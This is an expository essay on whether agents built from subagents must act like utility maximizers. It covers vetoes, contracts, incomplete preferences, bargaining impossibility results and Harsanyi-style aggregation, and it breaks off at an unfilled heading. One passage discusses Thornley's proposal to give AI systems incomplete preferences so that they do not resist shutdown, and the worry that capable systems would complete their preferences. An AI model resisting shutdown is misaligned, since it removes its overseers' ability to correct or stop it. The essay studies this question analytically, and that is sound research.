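The traders don't need such extreme tastes. Nate Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, describes a market in which Alice and Bob both like peppers and mushrooms. If *p* is the number of peppers and *m* the number of mushrooms, Alice's utility is proportional to 2 ln *p* + ln *m*, and Bob's to ln *p* + 2 ln *m*. The dialogue's own figures contain a slip in a derivative, but the example works with corrected ones. At a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice is content with 6 times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob with 1.5 times as many. Somebody now offers the market 60,000 peppers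 for 10,000 mushrooms:

- If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the market accepts, because Alice would take anything above about 49,700 peppers.
- If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the market refuses, because Bob would want more than 90,000.

The price was the same beforehand in both cases, so an observer who knew only the price couldn't have predicted the answer. Soares replies that this shows only that the market doesn't rank total quantities of goods. It might still rank the ways of dividing them between Alice and Bob, in which case who owns what would not be hidden.

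Adding hidden states can also make a system look safer than it is. Wentworth applies the method to a system that goes around a cycle, notices, and stops. Its preferences count as acyclic because "mountains, after one round trip" is a different option from "mountains, at the start". But if the description of an option includes everything that has happened so far, no system returns to the same option, so every system counts as acyclic, including Ana, Ben and Chloe when they vote by majority and lose $90. In a committee that represented those choices, every member would approve of each fee. Wentworth's argument is therefore informative only if the members value what an exploiter would take.

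### When a market has a representative agent

Economists have studied the same problem through the idea of a representative agent, an imagined utility maximizer whose choices would match those of the whole. Many models of national economies assume one exists. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this assumption has no plausible justification, even if every individual maximizes utility.

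In 1953, W. M. Gorman worked out when a group's purchases depend only on its total income, not on who has it. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, because otherwise moving a dollar from one person to another would change what the group buys. The coffee drinker and the tea drinker don't meet this condition, since one would spend the whole dollar on coffee and the other would spend it all on tea.

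People with different tastes can still have a representative agent if each spends a fixed share of their budget on each good, however rich they are, and always receives the same share of the group's income. If the coffee drinker and the tea drinker always had half the money each, their combined purchases would match those of one shopper who always spent half on coffee and half on tea. The $5 bet changes their shares, so their purchases no longer match that shopper's. Kirman points out that many government policies are meant to affect people differently, and may therefore replace one representative agent with another. An economist who uses the old one to predict such a policy's effects can be wrong.

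Without special assumptions, very little carries over from the individuals to the group. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established this in the 1970s for excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. A group's excess demand has three properties in common with an individual's:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
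- It depends only on relative prices.

Debreu proved that it need not have any others. For any function with these three properties, there are individuals with textbook preferences whose combined excess demand equals it at all prices above a minimum, which can be set as close to zero as we like. A group can therefore choose one bundle of goods when it could have had another, and later choose the second when it could have had the first, which a textbook consumer never does. Mantel showed that the result holds even if each individual divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

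These theorems support Wentworth's claim about markets but don't establish all of it. They describe how purchases depend on prices and incomes, not the willingness to accept whatever trades are offered. Readers of *Why Subagents?* who searched the economic literature for a more general theorem didn't find one.

Even when a representative agent exists, its preferences may conflict with those of the people it represents. Kirman describes an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, in which two consumers receive fixed shares of total income. Their representative agent makes exactly the purchases that they make together, but it prefers one of two situations while both consumers prefer the other. So we can find a utility function that fits the whole without learning which outcomes are good for its components.

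### Committees that choose among lotteries

Wentworth's argument covers only options without risk, but economists had already proved similar results for lotteries with known probabilities. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for choosers who can't compare every pair of lotteries. Its utility functions work in one direction, like Wentworth's weak utility function. A preferred lottery always has higher expected utility, but a lottery with higher expected utility isn't always preferred. One of the theorems was false as stated, but a correction (Aumann 1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity condition is stronger.

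Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a two-way result in 2004. As Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) restate it in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, preferences among lotteries satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E*ᵤ*(*p*) ≥ E*ᵤ*(*q*) for every *u* in *U*

where E*ᵤ*(*p*) is the expected utility of lottery *p* according to *u*. (The theorem also requires the set of outcomes to be compact, a mathematical condition that every finite set meets.) This is the pizza committee again, with members who maximize expected utility. If *U* needs only one member, the preferences are complete and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

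Choices among lotteries also reveal more about the members than choices among sure things. Suppose two people like both toppings, but one assigns utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to pizzas with plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and both toppings, while the other assigns 0, 2, 1 and 3. With vetoes, these two accept and refuse the same exchanges of pizzas as the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover. Now give each committee a ticket with a 1/4 chance of a pizza with both toppings and plain cheese otherwise, and offer to swap it for a pepperoni pizza. The new members accept, because the ticket is worth 0.75 to each of them and the pepperoni pizza is worth 1 to one and 2 to the other. The mushroom lover on the original committee refuses, because to that member the ticket is worth 0.25 and the pepperoni pizza is worth 0.

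Hara and colleagues also dropped transitivity, continuity and completeness, and kept only independence. They found that the preferences still fit a group of expected utility maximizers, but coalitions now hold the power to block a choice. The group finds *p* at least as good as *q* if no coalition unanimously prefers *q*. If each member alone counts as a coalition, everyone has a veto. If the members are Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the coalitions are the three pairs, the rule is majority voting.

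The structure of the coalitions determines which axioms hold. Preferences are complete if and only if they can be represented by a set of coalitions in which any two share a member. Any two of the three pairs share a member, so a majority vote among Ana, Ben and Chloe always gives an answer, even though the answers go in a circle. If preferences are complete, continuous and acyclic, we can choose the coalitions so that one member belongs to all of them. The body then strictly prefers one lottery to another only if that member does too, so every strict improvement raises that member's expected utility and the body can't go in a circle.

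The published abstract (2019) recommends this theory for decision-makers that consist of distinct individuals, who routinely violate transitivity. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the coalition result to any set of outcomes, provided each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes.

In all these theorems the probabilities are given, so the members can disagree about what they want but not about what is likely. Wentworth conjectured that an unexploitable system facing uncertainty behaves like a committee whose members have their own utilities and their own probabilities, and described the problem as wide open. The argument about the married couple's bets shows only the converse, that such a committee is unexploitable.

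### Whether there is a committee inside

Wentworth thinks the argument supports a theory of the human mind in which parts with competing wants negotiate over what a person does. One reader objected that people who divide the mind into parts mean more than that its preferences are incomplete. A person may be unable to rank two jobs because they lack information or time to think, and a committee can represent that person's choices too. The two pizza committees also show that different members can produce the same behavior, so a record of exchanges may not reveal who the members are, even when a committee exists.

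Wentworth acknowledged that a system can behave like a committee without containing one, but gave a reason to expect that systems that behave like committees will usually contain them. If an evolving system is built from parts with vetoes, a mutation that changes the parts' preferences still leaves the whole without cyclic preferences. If it is built in some other way, most mutations will introduce cycles and waste resources. Evolution should therefore improve a system more easily if it contains a committee than if it only behaves like one. This is a conjecture about biology, and the theorem doesn't support it. It also depends on the vetoes, because a mind in which the strongest impulse or the majority of impulses wins has parts but no protection against cycles.

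### Being safe from loss and wasting nothing

A veto protects each component from loss, but it doesn't always protect their combined property. Suppose the coffee drinker owns 10 teas, the tea drinker owns 10 coffees, and they never trade with each other. A middleman gives the coffee drinker 8 coffees for the teas, and gives the tea drinker 8 teas for the coffees. Both gladly accept, but together they now own 16 cups instead of 20. The middleman can do this only because the two could have gained by trading with each other and hadn't. Once the components have made every exchange that would benefit them both, nobody can reduce their combined property without making one of them worse off.

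Vetoes can also make a whole system turn down guaranteed gains. In Soares's dialogue, Alice and Bob are offered two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although both trades together would have left Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before. The dialogue calls a system weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also takes guaranteed gains like this one. A system needs strong efficiency to have a utility function, and Wentworth's side of the dialogue holds that groups usually have only the weak kind.

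Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about AI risk, makes a related distinction between inexploitable and adequate systems. House prices in a town may be far too high, but an investor who knows this can't profit without a way to bet against the houses. The market is inexploitable even though its prices are wrong. A system is adequate at some task if it leaves no obvious, cheap opportunity unused. In Yudkowsky's simplified model of research, a project needs both a researcher, who wants citations, and a grantmaker, who wants prestige. A project that would save many lives at little cost but bring neither citations nor prestige never starts. An altruistic researcher can't change this without finding an altruistic grantmaker.

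The people that project would have saved have no say in whether it happens. But Alice and Bob themselves miss out on the peppers, so they have a reason to change how they decide. Wentworth later came to think that capable components would make such a change, and he and David Lorell revised the 2019 position in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

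## The view that components will contract until the whole maximizes one utility function

In Wentworth's 2019 argument, the components could accept or veto each trade but could not bind themselves in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* adds contracts to the model and reaches the opposite conclusion, that utility maximizers with vetoes over one another have an incentive to sign contracts that leave the group with a single utility function. A single chooser with incomplete preferences has a similar incentive to complete them.

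Soares had persuaded Wentworth of this more than a year earlier, but neither developed the idea until the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, the incompleteness that his proposal relies on may not last.

### Soares's case against the veto

In Soares's dialogue, Alice and Bob each veto one of two trades that together would have brought Alice 2 peppers and left Bob no worse off. Soares doubts that two capable people would forgo this gain. They could accept both trades, after which Alice could give Bob one of her 2 extra peppers, and each would be a pepper better off. If the market's rules forbade such gifts, both would have a reason to find a way around them.

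Alice and Bob can also gain without any gift, if they agree early enough. Suppose they know they will get one of two offers, with equal probability. Under one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. Under the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If each has a veto, whoever would lose the dollar will block the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain $499,999.50. Soares thinks that sufficiently capable agents wouldn't even need a signed contract. They would follow what he calls logical decision theory, and so keep to a joint policy that makes both richer in expectation, even after learning which of them has to pay the dollar.

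In the dialogue, Wentworth objects that utility functions have no common unit, so the group can't simply maximize the sum of its members' utilities. Soares agrees and says the group also needs to know what each member considers fair.

The two sides end the dialogue closer to agreement. Wentworth's side points out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start making side deals over the body's energy supply just because clever traders would. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. His claim is about components that can notice a missed gain and act on it.

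### A contract about pizza

The 2023 article uses its authors, David and John, as the example. They have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about how to rank the options in between.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David each have a veto. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. We can't treat these refusals as indifference, because anchovy would then need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni needs a higher utility than mushroom.

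Suppose they will start with either a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza, at even odds, and then get one offer to trade. The offer will be anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, they keep what they start with, so David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

Before they know which pizza they will get, they can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They then get anchovy or pepperoni, at even odds. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The chance of anchovy is still 1/2, and the 1/2 chance of mushroom has become a 1/2 chance of pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

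This simple contract doesn't always work. If the chance of starting with mushroom is only 1/4, David gives up anchovy three times as often as John gives up mushroom, and David would do better to keep the vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery. John waives his veto for certain, and a random draw at the signing decides whether David waives his. If David's probability of waiving is 1/3, the chance of ending up with pepperoni is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4.

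| Arrangement | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both waive their vetoes | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

### From strong incompleteness to a utility function

The general argument starts from a pattern that *Why Not Subagents?* calls strong incompleteness. A system's preferences are strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The person who can't rank a nursing job against a musician's job, even when the hospital adds $20, also has strongly incomplete preferences. Since almost any option can come with a little extra money, most gaps in real preferences are strong in this sense.

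The first step is to show that a system with such a triple can always improve on its preferences. It adds a preference for C over A with probability *p*, and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes the system end up with C more often, and raising *q* makes it end up with C less often. The system starts with both at 1. If C is then more common than it was originally, the system lowers *p* until C is back at its old frequency. If C is less common, it lowers *q* instead. Because the frequency changes continuously, some setting must restore it exactly. The only remaining change is a shift of probability from A to B, which every component prefers to A. In the pizza example with uneven odds, waiving both vetoes cut the chance of anchovy from 3/4 to 1/4, so *p* stayed at 1 and *q* came down to 1/3.

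The next step is to prove that preferences without any such triple fit a utility function. Put each option in its own group, and merge two groups whenever the system ranks no member of one against any member of the other, until no more groups can merge. Now suppose the system prefers *x*, in one group, to *y*, in another, and let *z* be another member of *y*'s group. The system doesn't rank *y* against *z*, so it must rank *x* against *z*, because otherwise the three options would form the forbidden triple. It can't prefer *z* to *x*, because it would then also prefer *z* to *y*. So it prefers *x* to *z*. Repeating this reasoning shows that it prefers every member of *x*'s group to every member of *y*'s. The groups therefore form a single order, and each option's utility can be its group's position in that order, counting up from the least preferred.

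Together, these results imply that a system with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change them, so only preferences that are not strongly incomplete can be stable, and those fit a utility function. A strategy is dominated if another is better for at least one component and worse for none, and the authors summarize their result as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". Which utility function the whole ends up with depends on how the components bargain.

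The ladder ranks only sure outcomes, which is less than expected utility requires. But in the pizza example, one function that covers risky choices is twice David's utility plus John's, which gives cheese 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni 7, anchovy 7 and sausage 12. With uneven odds, the vetoes yield an expected 6.25 on this scale, and the contract with the lottery yields 7, the most that any contract can achieve. A single person with this utility function would always give up mushroom for anchovy, and wouldn't care whether they got anchovy or pepperoni. David and John do care, so the function doesn't determine how often David should waive his veto.

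### Short-sighted trading and changing values

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. One is that David and John veto any pizza they like less than the one they have, without considering what they could swap it for later, yet they sign the contract because of its effect on later trades. Wentworth and Lorell think this mix of short-sighted trading and far-sighted contracting is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. For example, the founders of a club can write rules for committee members who will think about only one item at a time.

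If David and John also look ahead while trading, they have to consider what they could trade each pizza for. Suppose a lot of vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. A mushroom pizza is then worth having even though neither David nor John likes it much. Its value falls as they run out of time to find a vegetarian, and also if they learn there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that fixed one ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date, so they would need to agree on a policy that covers such changes. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the argument to carry over to this case but don't prove it.

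The improvement also depends on which trades are possible. A reader imagined that David is dead and John is in prison. The pair would prefer John to be free, but has no preference between either of these outcomes and one in which John is dead and David is alive. This is strong incompleteness, but no contract can exploit it, because nobody can offer to bring David back. Another reader replied that a utility function then fits every trade the pair could make, which is true, but no longer because of the contract.

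### Avoiding the loss without completing the preferences

Thornley argues that a chooser with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The person with two job offers keeps their $20 by following this policy.

Thornley's approach also avoids missed gains if the chooser plans ahead. Suppose someone with the nursing contract knows that they can swap it for the musician's contract and that, if they do, the hospital will offer them nursing again with $20 more. Under Wentworth's veto rule, they refuse the swap because they don't prefer music to nursing, so they miss the raise. If they plan ahead, they make the swap and then either take the better-paid nursing job or stay with music. Either way, they don't end up with the original contract when a better one was available, and they still have no preference between the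 two careers.

Thornley says that a chooser who can't see the second offer coming won't know they have missed anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a far-sighted designer could still have a reason to change them. Thornley accepts this but distinguishes it from the traditional claim that capable agents would themselves see that they had to become utility maximizers.

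Even a designer may gain nothing by completing the preferences. Suppose there is an even chance that the hospital will offer the raise to someone who chose music, and an even chance that the orchestra will offer a raise to someone who chose nursing. A short-sighted person who chooses nursing with probability *p* misses a raise with probability

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

whatever *p* is. Fixing the choice in advance doesn't help unless one kind of offer is more likely than the other. Wentworth replied that small examples like this quietly assume that most trades never come up, and that the problem should matter less in a larger world with many opportunities to trade.

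Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved results that don't depend on the size of the example. Petersen calls a chooser invulnerable if they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the chooser compares whole plans and may follow any plan that is acceptable now, unless another acceptable plan was strictly better from an earlier point of view. If their preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, the rule makes them invulnerable, even under uncertainty. This holds whether they predict their later choices and reason backward or choose a plan at the start and stick to it. If they make a new plan at each step, Petersen's proof for uncertain cases also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

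The rule might still complete the preferences gradually, as each choice rules out others. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the chooser knows what choices may lie ahead, but it can happen if unexpected options appear. For example, someone who turns down nursing with the extra $20 to be a musician, and is then unexpectedly offered the nursing job at the old salary, has to refuse it, even though they don't rank it against music. But if salaries can be compared only within a career, the best-paid nursing job and the best-paid musician's job remain open however many choices the person has made.

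Wentworth objected that such a chooser in effect completes their preferences when they select a plan, because from then on they behave like someone with complete preferences that fit it. Petersen replied that the chooser could have selected another plan, and might do so if the same options came up again, so no single utility function covers all the choices they might make. For example, a person offered nursing, nursing with $20 more, or music may take either of the last two, which fits a utility function that ranks those two equally. If the options are instead nursing with $20 more, music, or music with $20 more, the same function predicts that the person will take the better-paid music job, but they may take nursing. Petersen is right about this, but Wentworth is right about what an observer would see after the plan is chosen, and his point is more useful for predicting a system that makes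 one plan and follows it indefinitely.

These replies concern a single chooser, and planning ahead is harder for a whole whose components want different things. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that they will be offered anchovy and then, if they accept it, pepperoni. A single person with their joint preferences would accept the anchovy, because nothing that could follow is worse than mushroom. But John likes anchovy less than mushroom, and he knows that David would veto trading the anchovy for pepperoni. So John vetoes the anchovy and they stay with mushroom, though both would rather have pepperoni. They can avoid this if David promises to accept the pepperoni. That promise is a contract, but it covers only these two offers and leaves all their other vetoes in place. A whole can therefore use contracts to avoid a particular loss without acquiring a complete ranking.

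### What a contract requires

David and John need a way to hold each other to the contract. In the example with even odds, each could decide separately whether to waive his veto. The table gives David's expected utility first and John's second.

| | John waives | John keeps his veto |
|---|---|---|
| David waives | 2.5, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| David keeps his veto | 3, 1 | 2, 1.5 |

David and John each do better by keeping their own veto, whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without enforcement they end up with 2 and 1.5. A one-sided promise doesn't help, because if David promises to waive his veto no matter what, John will keep his own and get 2.5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that the usual solution is for each side to make its commitment conditional on the other's. This requires the parties to reveal their strategies or, if they are computer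 programs, their source code, which may be impractical.

They also have to agree on terms. With uneven odds, both gain if David's probability of waiving is anywhere between 1/6 and 2/3. David wants it close to 1/6, which gives him about 2.875 and leaves John with about the 1.25 he already had, while John wants it close to 2/3, which gives John about 2 and leaves David with about 2.5. Soares suggests there may be natural fair solutions, such as giving each side a utility halfway between its best and worst deals. Here that would set the probability at 5/12 and give David about 2.69 and John about 1.63. This solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure either person's utility, but it works only if both accept it as fair.

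Agreement is harder if David and John don't know each other's tastes. To get better terms, David could exaggerate his love of anchovy and John his dislike of it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem can make full efficiency impossible. They considered a buyer and a seller of one object, each of whom knows what it is worth to them but not to the other. If the two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value in each range is possible, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The result assumes that no outsider adds money and that either side can refuse to take part if they expect to lose.

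For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium of this game, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, and lose the $20 they could have gained between them. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. They therefore miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but because these are the least valuable ones, they still get 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average. An outsider who wanted them to make every worthwhile trade would have to contribute an average of at least $16.67 each time they bargained.

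This obstacle is serious for components that start bargaining after they know what they want, but less so for those that can commit earlier. As Myerson and Satterthwaite note, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no outside money. Someone who knows their own value may expect to lose under these procedures and want to withdraw, but they couldn't if they had signed before learning it. The impossibility also depends on people's preferences. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

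Computer programs may have another solution. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove that agents that can commit to disclosing private information on certain conditions can, under suitable assumptions, reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. But the power to commit doesn't always help when one side has private information. In an example from *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), one player knows which of two situations they are in and the other chooses what to do. Without commitments, their payoffs total 6 on average. If both can commit to payments at the same time, they may still get 6, but they may also get stuck with 5 or less, because neither can gain by changing only their own commitment.

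Even when everyone has all the relevant information, someone has to find the missing contracts, draft them and enforce them. Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if those economists are right, a third party could profit by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. This is a good challenge, but the gains may be smaller than the cost of arranging the contracts. A market could then lack a utility function without offering anyone an easy profit.

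Finally, the argument depends on the components agreeing about which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks there is a 1/4 chance that they will start with mushroom, and John thinks there is a 3/4 chance. Each expects to be the one who has to make the sacrifice. David will accept a contract only if his probability of waiving is less than 2/3 of John's, and John will accept one only if David's probability is more than 3/2 of his own. No contract of this kind meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve the problem, and in this case they can. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each of them. If they trade mushroom for anchovy, David gains 2 and John loses 1, so David pays John $1.50. If they trade anchovy for pepperoni, John gains 2 and David loses 1, so John pays David $1.50. Each gains half a unit overall in both cases, so their disagreement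 about the odds doesn't matter. But these payments require money, or something else that both of them value.

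## Whether components that differ in beliefs, values or patience can merge into one agent

The contract about pizza gave David and John a joint utility function equal to twice David's utility plus John's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if expected utility maximizers combine into another expected utility maximizer that respects their unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, like this one. The proof assumes that the members agree about probabilities. Differences in their patience also cause problems for the merged agent over time. And the merged agent can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, even if its members think tossing a coin is the fair way to decide.

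### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Suppose Alice would like an apple and Bob would like a strawberry, and anyone who misses out gets a coconut, which both of them like least. The whole could use a coin in two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Alice gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
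| Separately | Alice gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Alice gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Alice has an even chance of an apple in both rows, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which row the whole picks, so the whole must be indifferent too. Let *W* be its utility function, with *W* = 0 if both get coconuts. Because the whole maximizes expected utility,

½*W*(apple, strawberry) = ½*W*(apple, coconut) + ½*W*(coconut, strawberry)

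Giving both of them their fruit is therefore worth the sum of what the two gifts are worth separately. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the choice affects only Alice, so the whole must rank lotteries as she does, and its utility must be a multiple of hers. The same is true of Bob when Alice's outcome is fixed, and these two multiples are the weights.

The weights are positive if the whole must prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for no one. Harsanyi's original, weaker condition required only that the whole be indifferent whenever all its members are. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) keeps the weaker condition because it allows negative weights, so a group can count a sociopath's wishes against an option.

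Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole maximizes expected utility and derives the form its utility function must take, so anyone who expects components to merge needs a separate argument, such as the one about contracts. The theorem also leaves the weights open. If the whole's preferences may be incomplete, it need not have a single set of weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that a whole of this kind corresponds to a set of weighted sums. The unanimity rule is an example, because no component objects to a change exactly when the change lowers no weighted sum with positive weights.

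### Disagreement about probabilities

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. Bob doesn't care about bets that involve only Alice's money, so a whole that respects unanimity must follow Alice on those and pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that gives her $1 if it rains. With Bob's money, it must pay no more than 10 cents for one that gives him $1. No single probability of rain explains both prices, so the whole must either do without one or ignore what Alice or Bob wants.

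Several theorems generalize this problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. If such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto-efficient decisions, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that even without this separation, two people who differ in both probabilities and utilities have no real compromise, because the only expected utility maximizers that share all their common preferences are the two people themselves. Philippe Mongin reached similar conclusions in 1995 within Savage's theory.

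One way out is to deny that unanimity always deserves respect. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler made this case in 2004 with a story about two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, supplies numbers, with the utility of not fighting set at 0 for both:

| | Chance that the first man wins | Utility if the first man wins | Utility if the second man wins | Expected utility of the duel |
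|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 1 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 15% | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |

Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious, because it depends on the men disagreeing about who is stronger. A merged agent that averages their probabilities and their utilities will refuse the duel. Gilboa and colleagues proved that if the merged agent has to respect unanimity only where the members' disagreements about probability don't matter, it must average their probabilities and utilities in this way, with suitable weights.

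Averaging goes wrong when the members learn something. In Dietrich's version of the story, the second man can win because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. Both men then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

| | First man's probability | Second man's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first man is stronger | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| The second man is stronger | 5% | 15% | 10% |
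| The second man has a better weapon | 10% | 70% | 40% |

If the whole updates its own average, the chance that the first man wins becomes 50/60, or about 83%, and the duel has a positive expected utility. But the first man now puts the chance at 94% and the second at 50%, so if the whole averages their new estimates instead, it gets 72%, and the duel is still a bad idea. A whole that takes a new average whenever its members learn something will therefore depart from its earlier plans, and a bookie can exploit it in the same way as the bettor who changed their mind about the Mars rover.

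Dietrich solves this by averaging probabilities geometrically. With two equally weighted members, the whole multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ruling out a possibility only rescales the probabilities of the others, so the result is the same whether updating happens before or after the whole combines the members' probabilities. Here the whole arrives at 80% either way. Dietrich proves that, under some technical conditions, only this kind of rule makes the whole update correctly and still respect unanimity when all members have the same beliefs. The whole's utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

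The rule makes the group an orthodox rational agent, but before the news arrives it still forbids a duel that both men want. Forbidding the duel may be wise, and a planner with authority over the men could impose the rule. But if the men could refuse to join, they would ask why they should give up control to an agent that rejects what they both prefer.

### Weights that shift toward the better forecaster

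Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what kind of agent two such people would agree to build. They choose its policy in advance, and each judges the policy by their own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-efficient if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, where each person's expected utility uses that person's own probabilities and the weights change over time:

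new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what the machine has observed

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she gives rain a probability of 0.9 while he gives it 0.1. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9. When two people have the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes and we get Harsanyi's sum.

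Critch uses the same probabilities in an example where a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. With fixed equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, and each of them expects 20. With shifting weights, it gives the whole cake to whoever was right, and each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No choice of fixed weights gives both of them as much as 27. The policy with shifting weights is in effect a bet on the color, which both want to make because they disagree.

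The weights can become very uneven even if the disagreement is small. Suppose Alice thinks it rains on 60% of days, Bob thinks it rains on 50%, and Alice is right. After 100 days with 60 days of rain, Alice's weight is about 0.88. After 1,000 days with 600 days of rain, her weight is more than 500 million times his. Bob agreed to this because he thought such a run of weather very unlikely, but he now has almost no influence and a strong reason to want a new agreement.

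It is debatable whether a machine like this is coherent. Critch shows that it behaves exactly like a single expected utility maximizer that is uncertain about the result of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin landed heads, Alice's beliefs and utility function are the correct ones, and if it landed tails, Bob's are. Rain is evidence for heads. One probability function and one utility function therefore fit the machine, but only if we count the coin as part of the world. An observer who looked only at who gets the cake would see the machine's values change with the weather, which is why Critch's result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. The machine would also refuse any set of bets that was certain to lose money, because accepting it would leave at least one person worse off than refusing all the bets, and nobody better off, which a Pareto-efficient policy doesn't allow.

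Critch's proof assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob suspects that Alice has seen a weather forecast, he should try to learn from her before he bets against her. People might also lie about their beliefs or about how well they could do without an agreement. And the proof doesn't determine the starting weights, since a machine that cares only about Alice is Pareto-efficient too. Economists have nevertheless found weights that shift over time in real families.

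### Patient and impatient components

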